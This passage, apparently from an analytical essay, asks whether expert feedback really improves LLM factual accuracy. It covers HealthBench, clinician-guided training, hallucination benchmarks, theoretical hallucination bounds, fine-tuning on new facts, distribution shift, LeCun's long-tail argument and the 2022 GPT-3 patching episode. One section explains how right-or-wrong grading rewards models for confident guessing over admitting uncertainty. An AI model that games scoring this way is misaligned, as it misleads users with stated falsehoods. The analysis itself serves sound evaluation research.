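GPT-5.4 beat the physicians by 15.3 points in the clinicians' version but by only 4.4 on its own, so most of the lead came from the software around the model. Becker's Physician Leadership points out that OpenAI built the benchmark and tested its own models on it.

A score of 59 does not mean that 41% of the answers were wrong, because an answer can also lose points for omitting something useful. Physicians produced about a third of the examples by deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI included the hardest conversations at 3.5 times their natural frequency. In another OpenAI test, clinicians tried 6,924 conversations before the release, and physicians rated all but about 28 of the replies (99.6%) safe and accurate, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces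 ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional*. The true error rate in ordinary clinical use could be far from either figure, since the first set of conversations was unusually hard and the second consisted of whatever the clinicians thought to try.

By June 2026, physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 model replies for OpenAI. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 replies and rated those from the newest model, GPT-5.5 Instant, above those from older models and those that other physicians had written without AI. OpenAI also monitors real health conversations automatically, and the share of replies with at least one flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months. The announcement gives no starting rate, so the share could have fallen from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%. Even 0.29% would mean 2.9 million flagged replies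 per billion, although automatic flags can be mistaken.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers a narrower change. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped OpenAI to improve GPT-5's replies to people in distress. Some wrote ideal replies, some rated the model's replies, and others advised on the guidelines that defined a good one. OpenAI then measured the updated model in three ways:

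| Kind of conversation | Automated test: acceptable replies, August 2025 version → update | Clinicians' ratings: fall in undesired replies, compared with GPT-4o | Real use: estimated fall in replies that broke the guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 27% → 92% | 39% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% → 91% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% → 97% | 42% | 80% |

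The automated test results are most favorable for psychosis and emotional reliance. In the first row, unacceptable replies fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, while the clinicians saw a drop of 39%. Some of the gap may arise because the two comparisons start from different models. It may also arise because OpenAI trained the model on its own guidelines and then scored it against them, while the clinicians used their own judgment. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so no model could have satisfied all of them. OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the failure rates are much higher than in everyday use.

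These results show that clinicians' feedback can greatly change a model's behavior within a few months. However, the test measured how well the model responded to a distressed person, not whether its statements were true. The two sometimes overlap, as in one of OpenAI's examples, where the model gently tells a frightened user that no aircraft can steal or insert their thoughts.

### How much of the gain the experts caused

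Step 2 of the critics' argument credits expert correction with much of the improvement in accuracy. The studies above compare different things, and most of them cannot test that claim:

| Comparison | What differed | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and InstructGPT | Contractors' examples and rankings | The effect of ordinary human feedback |
| GPT-4 before and after post-training | All of post-training | The effect of post-training as a whole |
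| GPT-5 in August and October 2025 | Clinician-guided training, changes to the product and perhaps more | Roughly, the effect of clinicians' guidance on behavior |
| GPT-5.4 with and without the clinicians' version of ChatGPT | Software around the model | The effect of that software |
| GPT-5.5 Instant and older models | Potentially everything | How fast the product improved |

None of these studies isolates the effect of professional knowledge. To do that, a developer would have to train one copy of a base model on physicians' feedback and another on laypeople's feedback about the same prompts. The closest experiment, by Gunjal and colleagues, found that model-written rubrics based on reference answers worked about as well as physicians' rubrics. Both kinds of rubric drew on expert knowledge, so the comparison doesn't show how much that knowledge helped.

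OpenAI credits the 2026 health gains to both better models and the physicians' work. The two effects are hard to separate even in principle, because the company turns physicians' reviews into tests as well as training material. If researchers use such a test to choose between two pre-training methods, the physicians have influenced the new model without correcting any of its answers. Smith and Marks's description of experts fixing mistakes one by one doesn't cover this kind of influence.

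So step 2 is plausible for bedside manner, caution and popular misconceptions. The GPT-4 comparison counts against it for the kind of knowledge that exams test, although GPT-4 is an old model and developers now use far more computing power for post-training.

### Wrong answers and abstentions in current models

Many factual tests do not show whether a model made fewer errors because it knew more or because it abstained more often. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, 4,326 short factual questions on which GPT-4o and Claude scored below 50% at the time. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) removed duplicates and wrong reference answers, reducing the set to 1,000 questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result on this smaller set in September 2025, with an F1 score of 55.6.

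F1 combines the share of all questions a model gets right with the share of its attempted answers that are right. If c is the first share and a is the share of questions it attempts, the formula simplifies to

F1 = 2c / (1 + a)

A model that attempts every question and gets 55.6% right scores 55.6 and is wrong on the other 44.4%. A model that attempts only 60% of the questions and gets 44.5% of the full set right has the same score, but it is wrong on only 15.5%. The second model is much safer for someone who cannot check the answers.

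AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, reports the two kinds of failure separately. Its questions cover business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero. The firm also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not fully correct. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the results at the launch in November 2025, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) gives those from late 2026. The remaining percentages in this table follow from the published ones:

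| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, late 2026 | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% |

The improvement within a year is very large, and the table probably understates it because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 makes fewer errors mainly because it has more knowledge, but when it lacked the right answer, it still gave a wrong one more than half the time.

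Google's Gemini 4 models had the lowest hallucination rate in late 2026, at 4%. Earlier in the year, the lowest rate on the older questions was 17%, according to Artificial Analysis. A model does not need much knowledge to have a low rate. LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, had the second-lowest rate in late 2026, at 8%.

Whether a more accurate model or a more cautious one is better depends on how much harm a mistake does. Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% of the questions right and 12% wrong. Suppose a more cautious model got 50% right and had a hallucination rate of 4%, which would make it wrong on 2% of all questions. If a mistake did as much harm as a right answer did good, Claude Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 12 = 67 and the cautious model would score 50 − 2 = 48. If a mistake did nine times as much harm, Claude Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29 and the cautious model would score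 50 − 9 × 2 = 32.

The test also provides some evidence about patches, because Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps others private. A model corrected only on the published questions should score higher on those. Across 86 models, scores averaged 0.2 points higher on the private questions, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991. So fixes for particular published questions contribute very little to the models' scores. However, the private questions are of the same kind as the public ones, so these results are not evidence about unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

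### Why obscure facts cause errors

For arbitrary facts, the bound from Kalai and colleagues depends on the share of facts that appear only once in training, because that share provides an estimate of how many facts the model has not seen. An earlier version of the result, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), left out prompts and the option of answering "I don't know".

Suppose the training text mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's three times, and two other people's once each. An estimator that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of mentions that are one-offs, here 20%, as the chance that the next mention will concern someone new. The text contains no pattern that would reveal a new person's birthday, so a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. A model that remembers every date it has read but guesses whenever someone new comes up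 will still be wrong on about 0.2 × 364/365 = 19.9% of birthday questions.

Ten mentions are too few for the theorem itself, which says that with a probability of at least 99%

err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of one-offs among N training examples, |E| is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, and δ measures miscalibration. With s = 0.2, 364 possible wrong dates and a billion examples, the bound is 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0050 − δ, or about 19% if δ is near zero. With ten million examples it falls to about 15%, and with ten thousand it is below zero and therefore uninformative. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is at most slightly above s, so for large training sets the bound is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

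The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Each fact is random and independent of the others, so knowing one does not help with the next.
- The training text contains no false answers.
- Users ask about the same range of things as the training text covers, with the same frequencies.
- Each fact can appear in only one form.
- The model is well calibrated.

Relaxing the middle three assumptions would tend to raise the error rate. The first assumption matters most for deciding where the theorem applies. Birthdays and the titles of obscure dissertations fit it well, but the warfarin question does not. Ibuprofen and naproxen are in the same drug class and share the relevant risk, so a model can get naproxen right by learning the pattern.

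Abstaining can break the calibration assumption. A base model imitates its training text, including how often a date or "I don't know" appears in it. If the model abstained on every unfamiliar birthday, it would make no errors there, but it would no longer match the text. δ would then be large, and the bound would no longer imply any errors. Post-training can produce this change.

Another line of theory concerns the trade-off between avoiding false output and producing a wide variety of true output. In this theory, a language is a set of valid strings, and an algorithm must keep generating strings from it. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) shows that for any chosen hallucination rate above zero, there is some collection of languages for which no algorithm can achieve a lower rate, however narrow its output. These collections are specially built, and the result does not establish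 whether medicine or law resembles them.

Obscure facts are only one source of error. Kalai and colleagues list several others:

- Some models are poorly suited to a task. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. It processes the word as a few tokens rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word and correctly counted one.
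- Some problems need more computation than any computer can do, such as decrypting a well-encrypted message.
- The training text contains falsehoods, and models repeat them. Post-training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, which matches the GPT-4 result on TruthfulQA.
- A prompt may differ from anything in the training text. For example, a model may have read the riddle about a pound of feathers and a pound of lead less often than one might think, and get it wrong.

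Expert feedback probably helps most with the repeated falsehoods. Better reasoning solved the letter-counting problem. For the decryption problem, feedback would only teach the model to respond that it cannot do the task.

### How grading rewards guessing

Post-trained models still guess, even though abstaining can prevent many errors. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers try to do well on. Most of these tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help a model's score, however unlikely the guess is to be right.

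On 1,000 questions about birthdays it had never seen, a model that always guessed would get about 3 right and rank above a model that always abstained and scored 0, despite stating about 997 falsehoods. If graders deducted a point for each wrong answer, the guesser would score about −994. The paper examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies from 1 to 10, and an honest "I don't know" may still score lower than a fairly good reply that contains a hallucination.

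Expert rubrics can avoid this problem, but only if the penalties are large enough. In the invented warfarin rubric, a model that says it isn't sure and sends the person to a pharmacist earns 5 of the 12 points, a score of 0.42. A complete, correct answer scores 1, and a wrong answer that also mentions the pharmacist scores −0.25. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than admitting uncertainty whenever the model has more than a 53% chance of being right. Most pharmacists would want it to be far surer than that before it advised a patient on warfarin. To raise the threshold to 90%, the penalty for calling the combination safe would have to grow from 8 points to 63, but HealthBench allows no penalty above 10 for a single criterion.

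Expert feedback can therefore encourage guessing even when every expert grades accurately. If experts give the highest marks to the most complete and confident answer and low marks to a cautious one, they reward the model for confident guesses that happen to be right.

### What happens when experts teach new facts

Experts can supply obscure facts that a model lacks, but this can make the model hallucinate more, as Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They first asked a base version of Google's PaLM 2 thousands of factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organization. They posed each question with ten different sets of worked examples and drew 17 answers for each set. They classed a fact as unknown to the model if none of the 170 answers was right.

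They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equal amounts of data with different mixtures of known and unknown facts, and tested the copies on other facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. If the researchers stopped training at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did little harm. By 50 passes the model had memorized them all, and its accuracy on the test had dropped:

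| Facts used for fine-tuning | Test accuracy at the best stopping point | Test accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Facts the base model always got right | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Facts it sometimes got right | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Unknown facts | 37.5% | 25.8% |

(A fact belongs in the first row if the model's most probable answer was right with all ten sets of examples, and in the second if it was right with only some of them.)

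With longer training, the copy trained on unknown facts also got worse at test questions that the base model always answered correctly. Its accuracy on them fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes, while its accuracy on unknown test facts rose only from 0.6% to 3.2%.

Gekhman and colleagues summarized the pattern with a simple equation, in percentage points:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of the data that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and learned)

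If half the fine-tuning data is known and half unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%. If it also learns the unknown half, its score should fall to about 36.4%. The researchers also tested seven types of fact absent from the fine-tuning data. Learning known facts still helped and learning unknown ones still hurt, but the effects were smaller (+3.2 and −3.0).

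The experiment used one fairly old model and short trivia questions, and developers can avoid most of the harm by stopping training early or leaving out the unknown facts. The best training data consisted of facts that the model got right only some of the time, like the warfarin answer with its starting probability of 20%. This still suggests that expert corrections are most useful for facts the model has half learned, because they help it use what it already has. Supplying a fact it never learned may teach it to state things it has no basis for.

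*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews later work that reached similar conclusions. Sun and colleagues (2025) found that after a model learns a new fact, it becomes more likely to use the words of the answer even in unrelated contexts. Many researchers who train models for factual accuracy now try to bring out what the model learned in pre-training rather than add to it. Kang and colleagues (2024) found that when a fine-tuned model can't answer a question, it imitates the responses to unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. If experts answered those questions with specific facts, the model tends to invent specific facts. By the same logic, experts who wrote "I don't know" for facts the model lacked could teach it to abstain on other questions, even where nobody had corrected its answers.

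## What makes a prompt unanticipated

Step 4 of the critics' argument, that users will ask things nobody covered, can mean three different things. The pre-training text may contain nothing like the prompt. The experts may have given no feedback on anything like it. Or nobody may have tested the model on anything like it before release. A prompt can be new in one of these ways and familiar in another, as some invented cases show:

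| Prompt | Pre-training text | Expert feedback | Tests before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen with warfarin, after the pharmacist's correction | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Naproxen with warfarin | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| The title of an obscure dissertation, from a private test | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| A drug approved last month, which pharmacists added during fine-tuning | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
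| A tax rule announced after the model's release | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Each gap causes a different problem. If the pre-training text didn't cover a prompt, the model may lack the knowledge to answer it. If the expert feedback didn't cover it, the answer depends on how well corrections on other prompts transfer (step 3). If the tests didn't cover it, nobody has measured how often the model gets such prompts wrong (part of step 5).

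The naproxen question is unanticipated in the sense the critics' argument requires, because both the experts and the testers missed it. Smith is right that trainers cannot anticipate every blunder, but this does not limit the text the model learned from, which probably includes a good deal about naproxen and warfarin.

Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) make a similar distinction in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*. They reviewed 449 papers that test whether language models cope with new material, and recorded whether the data in each experiment differed between pre-training and later training, between later training and testing, or between pre-training and testing.

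### Six kinds of novelty

It also matters what is new about a prompt. Researchers use the term distribution shift for any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. In covariate shift, people ask different questions, but the right answer to each question stays the same. In concept shift, the right answer to the same question changes. (Hupkes and colleagues call this label shift, a term that other researchers use for something else.)

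The mildest case is a reworded question, such as "Can I take Advil with Coumadin?", which is the ibuprofen question with brand names. This is covariate shift, and a model that has learned the brand names should be able to answer it.

A familiar puzzle with one decisive change seems even less unusual, but can be harder. For example, someone could change the riddle about a pound of feathers and a pound of lead so that there are two pounds of feathers. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives a simple account of how a model can fail on such prompts. The right answer depends on a core feature, here the two weights, but in training a superficial feature, such as the riddle's wording, nearly always predicts it too. If 99% of the training prompts that look like this riddle have the answer "they weigh the same", a model that recognizes only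 the wording will get 99% of them right, but every altered version wrong. A model that compares the weights will get all of them right, but will score only one percentage point higher on the training prompts. A model can fail in the same way on an altered version of the Monty Hall puzzle, which is about a prize behind one of three doors.

Some prompts combine known facts in a new way. For example, a user might ask about a painkiller for a patient who takes warfarin, has kidney disease and is due to have a tooth out. The pre-training text probably covers each fact, but perhaps not all of them together. A thousand drugs make about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three, so no team of pharmacists could review every combination individually.

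Facts newer than the training data pose a different problem. If a medical authority changes its advice after a model is trained, an answer that was right becomes wrong, and the model can't discover this from its training data. It needs a search engine, a database or more training. Concept shift can also come from a change of setting. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. Adding the setting to the prompt solves that problem.

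A user may also ask for a new kind of task, such as filling in a form that a regulator has just invented. Zhao points out that a few worked examples in the prompt can help by acting as a very small training set. Unrepresentative examples can mislead the model.

Finally, a long conversation that changes topic may become unlike anything the experts graded, even if each message is ordinary. For example, someone might mention warfarin, discuss travel plans for forty messages, and then ask whether two tablets would be better than one. The model will have written half of that conversation. If each of ten messages could be any of 100 kinds, there would be 10²⁰ possible sequences, and an expert who grades single replies to short prompts would see almost none of them.

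### Why the edge of the training distribution is hard to find

Critics often say that models fail "outside the training distribution". That idea was fairly clear when researchers trained a model on one labeled collection and tested it on another, but it is much less clear for a model trained on a large part of the web. Zhao describes the pre-training text as a mixture of many sources, each with its own share, that developers neither fully control nor fully describe. A prompt's subject might appear in that text twice or a million times, so whether the prompt is "inside" or "outside" is a matter of degree. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) also calls the boundary blurry.

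Neural networks classify photographs well even when they fall outside the convex hull of the training data, so *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) concludes that being outside the hull is a poor guide to failure. The hull is one geometric way to define the edge of the training data. Researchers represent each training example as a point in a space with many dimensions, and the hull is the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. A new example inside it calls for interpolation, and one outside it calls for extrapolation. The paper argues that with more than about 100 dimensions, new examples almost never fall inside. For points scattered evenly through a ball in d dimensions, the number needed to enclose a typical new point grows roughly as 2^(d/2)/d, which is about 11 trillion when d = 100. In tests on image collections,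 about 1% of new photographs fell inside the hull when they were described by only 30 of the 512 features that a trained network computes.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that most new examples do fall inside the hull in the last hidden layer of typical networks. Closeness to the training examples also predicted accuracy better than being inside or outside the hull did. Closeness seems a more useful idea, but it requires a measure, and for text the choice of measure matters a great deal.

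Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, show how often test questions can be new to a model in wording but not in content. They searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for items that were worded differently from a test question but had the same content, so that learning to solve one would be enough to solve the other. They found at least one such duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems. Standard filters mostly look for shared strings of text, and the best one removed only 6.5% of the duplicates. Such filters would therefore classify nearly all of these questions as new to the model, although hardly any had new content.

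Developers can get this wrong about their own data. Spiesberger and colleagues also found at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in one of Olmo 3's post-training sets. The developers have since fixed this. The researchers found no duplicates of MuSR, a set of long reasoning problems, but had searched only 1% of the pre-training text.

Outsiders are in a much worse position with commercial models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, and the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about, and no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

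New disclosure laws have helped only a little. The first filings by OpenAI and Anthropic under a California law described their training data in broad terms, as PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports. The European Union has enforced a requirement for public summaries since August 2026, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the template limits the detail to protect trade secrets. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which assessed 80 of these summaries, found many vague or incomplete. Even a good summary would only list the sources, but a critic who wants to show that a prompt is new needs to know that nothing similar appears in them.

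When a critic says that a model failed because a question lay outside its training distribution, the critic is usually guessing. Hupkes and colleagues use the term "assumed shift" for research with the same weakness, in which nobody checked that the training and test data differ. If the critic inferred from the failure that the question lay outside the distribution, the case cannot also serve as evidence that models fail there.

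There are two fairly reliable ways around the problem. A critic can ask about an event that happened after the model's release, although the event may still be of a familiar kind. Researchers can also train a small model themselves. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained one on simple children's stories with essentially no typing errors, then gave it text with typing errors, which the researchers could be confident it had hardly ever seen.

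### LeCun's long tail

The best-known version of the argument from uncovered prompts comes from Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist when he made it in a 2024 interview. According to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he granted that people's questions are often very similar, so developers can collect data and fine-tune a model for "80% or whatever" of what people will ask. But he said the remaining prompts are too numerous for anyone to cover, and that a user who finds one unlike anything in the model's training will get complete nonsense. He concluded that the system ends up as "a giant lookup table".

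Fridman asked whether it was really so easy to write a sensible prompt that breaks a model. LeCun mentioned adding a random string of characters and translating a few words into another language. Fridman then asked what fraction of the prompts people are likely to write would break a model. LeCun replied that the tail is long but gave no fraction.

His wording mixes two kinds of coverage. The 80% refers to fine-tuning, but the prompts on which he says a model behaves properly also include those from pre-training and any similar to them. The naproxen question is therefore uncovered if only fine-tuning counts, but covered if pre-training counts too. The claim also depends on what "similar" means. If it means "close enough for the training to carry over", then models fail on everything else by definition. If it means similar in wording or subject, the claim could be false, and researchers can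 test it.

LeCun repeated the argument in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with a Google executive. He focused on experts who supply answers for post-training and said that widening the range of questions becomes "ridiculously expensive", but this time he gave no percentage. He also said that a model can seem to lack a very basic concept because nobody trained it for "a particular version of the question". This claim is close to the strong reading of the critics' argument.

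However, LeCun makes an exception for coding and mathematics. In a 2026 interview with an investor in his new company, which is building an alternative to language models, he says that language models work well in these fields because much of the reasoning there consists of manipulating symbols (Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*). But programmers and mathematicians also ask an endless variety of questions. If models handle that variety, a long tail alone doesn't make them fail, and LeCun's argument also depends on his separate claim that they reason badly about other subjects.

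### Measuring the tail

LeCun's 80% was a rough guess, but the general shape of his argument is easy to calculate. Suppose there are a million kinds of prompt and their frequencies follow Zipf's law, a pattern first noticed in the frequencies of words. The kind ranked tenth is then a tenth as common as the commonest kind, and the kind ranked thousandth is a thousandth as common. If experts cover the commonest k kinds out of N, the share of queries they reach is

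share = H(k) / H(N), where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

H(1,000,000) is 14.39 and H(10,000) is 9.79, so covering the 10,000 most common kinds reaches 9.79/14.39, or about 68%, of queries. Covering 100,000 kinds reaches about 84%, so ten times as much work adds 16 percentage points. Reaching LeCun's 80% would take about 56,000 kinds, and reaching 99% would take about 866,000.

These figures depend heavily on how quickly the frequencies fall. In the more general version of the law, the kind with rank r has a frequency proportional to 1/rˢ, and the ordinary version has s = 1:

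| Kinds covered, out of a million | s = 0.8 | s = 1 | s = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 36% | 68% | 91% |
| 100,000 | 61% | 84% | 97% |

The million is an assumption too, because "kind" has no natural size. Painkillers with warfarin could be one kind of prompt or fifty.

A company with records of real use can avoid guessing the shape of the tail. It can use the Good–Turing estimate, the estimator behind the birthday bound. The chance that the next prompt will be of a new kind is roughly the share of logged prompts that are the only one of their kind. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot has logged 200 prompts: 80 about doses, 60 about interactions, 40 about side effects, 8 about storage, and 12 that are each the only one of their kind. The estimate is 12/200, or 6%. This works because if one prompt is removed from the log at random, its kind still appears among the other 199 unless it was one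 of those 12.

If there were a million kinds of prompt and their frequencies followed Zipf's law, the next prompt after a log of 100,000 would have about a 31% chance of being of a new kind. After a million prompts the chance would be 15%, and after ten million it would be under 3%. A company with heavy traffic can therefore see most of the rare kinds, but having experts correct the answers to them takes much more work. The estimate also assumes that the next prompt comes from the same source as the log, so it would not help the pharmacy in the week after a drug recall, or if a hospital started using the same chatbot.

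### Uncovered does not mean failed

The main objection to LeCun's argument is that all these calculations measure coverage and leave out how well the model transfers what it has learned to uncovered queries. If experts cover 84% of queries, the model may still answer most of the other 16% correctly. LeCun made much the same point about images in his own 2021 paper, which found that networks do well on examples outside the convex hull of their training data.

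Zhao proves that no training method can guarantee good answers to prompts on which the training data contains no information, which might seem to rescue the argument. Two possible worlds could agree on everything in the training data and still have opposite right answers to all of those prompts. Training would produce the same model in both worlds, so the model would have to be wrong in at least one of them.

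But the proof holds only if the right answers in the old region don't constrain those in the new one. That may be true of arbitrary facts such as birthdays, but it isn't true of answers about naproxen and ibuprofen, because the two drugs share a risk.

Zhao also presents a more hopeful result, by Ben-David and colleagues, for models that sort inputs into two classes:

error on new inputs ≤ error on old inputs + d/2 + λ

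The term d measures how easily models of the given type can tell the new inputs from the old, and λ is the lowest combined error that any one such model could achieve on both. If both are small, a model that does well on the old inputs must also do well on the new ones. Estimating d requires a sample of the new inputs, but not their correct answers. A hospital could collect a month of questions and compare them with the old ones, but this is impossible for questions no one has thought of yet.

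How much the uncovered prompts matter therefore depends on the model's error rate on them. Suppose experts covered 84% of queries and the model is wrong on 2% of those. If it fails on every uncovered query, as LeCun's phrase "complete nonsense" implies, it is wrong on 17.7% of all queries. If it is wrong on 10% of the uncovered queries, the overall rate is 3.3%, and if they are no harder than the rest, the overall rate stays at 2%. The overall rate can also understate the risk for someone with an unusual question, who in the second case faces a 10% chance of a wrong answer, about three times the average.

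## Whether corrected answers are patches: the public cases

Much of the critics' evidence that corrections don't carry over comes from one recurring pattern. A critic publishes a question that a model got wrong. Some time later the model gets it right, and the critic concludes that someone at the company fixed that particular question. There are at least four possible explanations for a repaired answer:

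- Targeted correction: the company saw the question and trained the model on it or on close copies.
- A general update: the company released a better model for other reasons.
- New text: people discussed the question online, and a later model learned from what they wrote.
- Chance: the model didn't change, and sampling happened to produce a better answer.

Only a targeted correction could be a patch, and even that might improve answers to other questions.

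### The GPT-3 episode of 2022

Smith (2022), in *Chatbots*, asked GPT-3 four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with your eyes closed. Two of the answers were yes, one was no, and one was that it depended, followed by a question about whether he had a TV. He also asked eight times why Donald Trump's use of the word "great" on Twitter was correlated with the temperature in Pyongyang three days later. None of the eight replies made sense. According to one, the tweets brought business to the North Korean economy.

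That article appeared on January 3. In March, a student sent Smith an OpenAI document that mentioned InstructGPT's contractors. He suspected the contractors were cleaning up GPT-3's answers by hand, so he asked his old questions again on March 18, as he describes in Mind Matters' *The AI Illusion*. GPT-3 now advised against the stairs both times he asked, and answered every time that it knew of no reason for the Pyongyang correlation.

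Smith then invented new questions. GPT-3 answered that a box is easier to catch than an angry cat because boxes are larger. He predicted to one of his sons that the labelers would soon fix this, and the next day GPT-3 answered that a box is easier to catch because it is stationary. He lists seven questions whose answers changed that night. For example, GPT-3 had found "no definitive answer" to whether he should start a campfire with a match or a bat, and now it chose the match. But when he asked whether a box or a match was better for starting a fire, it again found no definitive answer. Smith took this as confirmation that people had corrected the answers to the exact questions he had asked.

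Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, repeated Smith's account on his blog, under a headline about an army of humans fixing GPT-3's bad answers. Katyanna Quach, a reporter at The Register, then asked OpenAI about it, and a spokesperson denied that the company hired anyone to edit the model's answers. Smith wrote that he had been mistaken, and Gelman changed his headline and added a correction. But Smith was still puzzled by the overnight changes, because he had asked some questions repeatedly on both days, and each got the same bad answer every time on the first day and the same good answer every time on the second.

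OpenAI's release dates explain most of what he saw. InstructGPT did become the default model between his two tests. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced the change on January 27, 24 days after his first article. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) quotes Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, on how InstructGPT differs from GPT-3. Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might bring up relativity and the Big Bang, because it predicts how text on a random web page would continue. The question about the TV looks like the same kind of prediction.

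OpenAI released a second update, text-davinci-002, just before the March test. *Edit, Insert, and Completions in GPT-3*, a forum post, dates the release to March 15. A reader of Gelman's blog later ran Smith's questions on this version and the previous one, with the randomness set to zero. The older version's answers resembled those Smith got on March 18, and the newer version's resembled those from March 19. So Smith had probably switched models overnight without noticing.

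New training text probably does not explain the answers to Smith's own questions. OpenAI says in *Introducing Insert and Edits Capabilities* that it trained text-davinci-002 on data as recent as June 2021, half a year before his article. But Smith also retried some questions that the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had published in August 2020, and the training text could have included those.

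Targeted correction is also unlikely for the January questions. OpenAI says it took InstructGPT's training prompts only from people who had used an earlier InstructGPT model. To correct Smith's questions before the January release, the company would have had to find them, label them and retrain the model within 24 days. The answers more likely improved because of feedback on other people's prompts, which would be transfer. Smith was right that contractors had helped, but their work seems to have improved answers to questions they had never seen.

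One test supports Smith's original suspicion. In *humans pretending to be robots pretending to be human*, a forum discussion of the episode, a reader asked text-davinci-002 whether grape juice tastes better with sour milk and got Smith's corrected answer, a plain no, every time, even at the highest randomness setting. The model also said no to sour cream in grape juice, but it called sour cream in wine a matter of personal preference. The reader concluded that people had supplied some answers directly and that those corrections did not generalize. However, a model can be very consistent without having trained on the question, and an evasive answer about taste is a minor error at most. Smith's later test also counts against a hand-written fix. On March 19, GPT-3 had told him not to grade students with random numbers, but on March 28 it told him that no one answer fits all situations.

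### How much chance can explain

The two good answers about the stairs are weak evidence that anything had changed. One of the four January answers was right, which suggests a success rate of about 1/4. At that rate, an unchanged model would give two right answers in a row about 6% of the time (1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16).

Four answers are too few to give a reliable rate, though. The chance of two right answers was 25% if the true rate was 50%, and 1% if it was 10%. If every rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely before January, averaging over the rates, weighted by how well each fits the January answers, gives a 1/7 chance of two right answers, or about 14%.

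Chance is a much weaker explanation for the Pyongyang answers. After eight bad answers out of eight, the probability of two good answers in a row is only 1/55 by the same method. The release dates and the answers that stayed the same all day are also evidence of an update.

Retesting only the failures makes random variation look more like progress. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting each of 100 questions right. It will fail about 50 the first time. If a critic asks only those 50 again, the model will get about 25 right, and the critic may think someone has fixed half of its mistakes. If the critic repeated all 100, about 25 of the earlier successes would become failures, and the score would stay at about 50.

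### Alexander and Marcus

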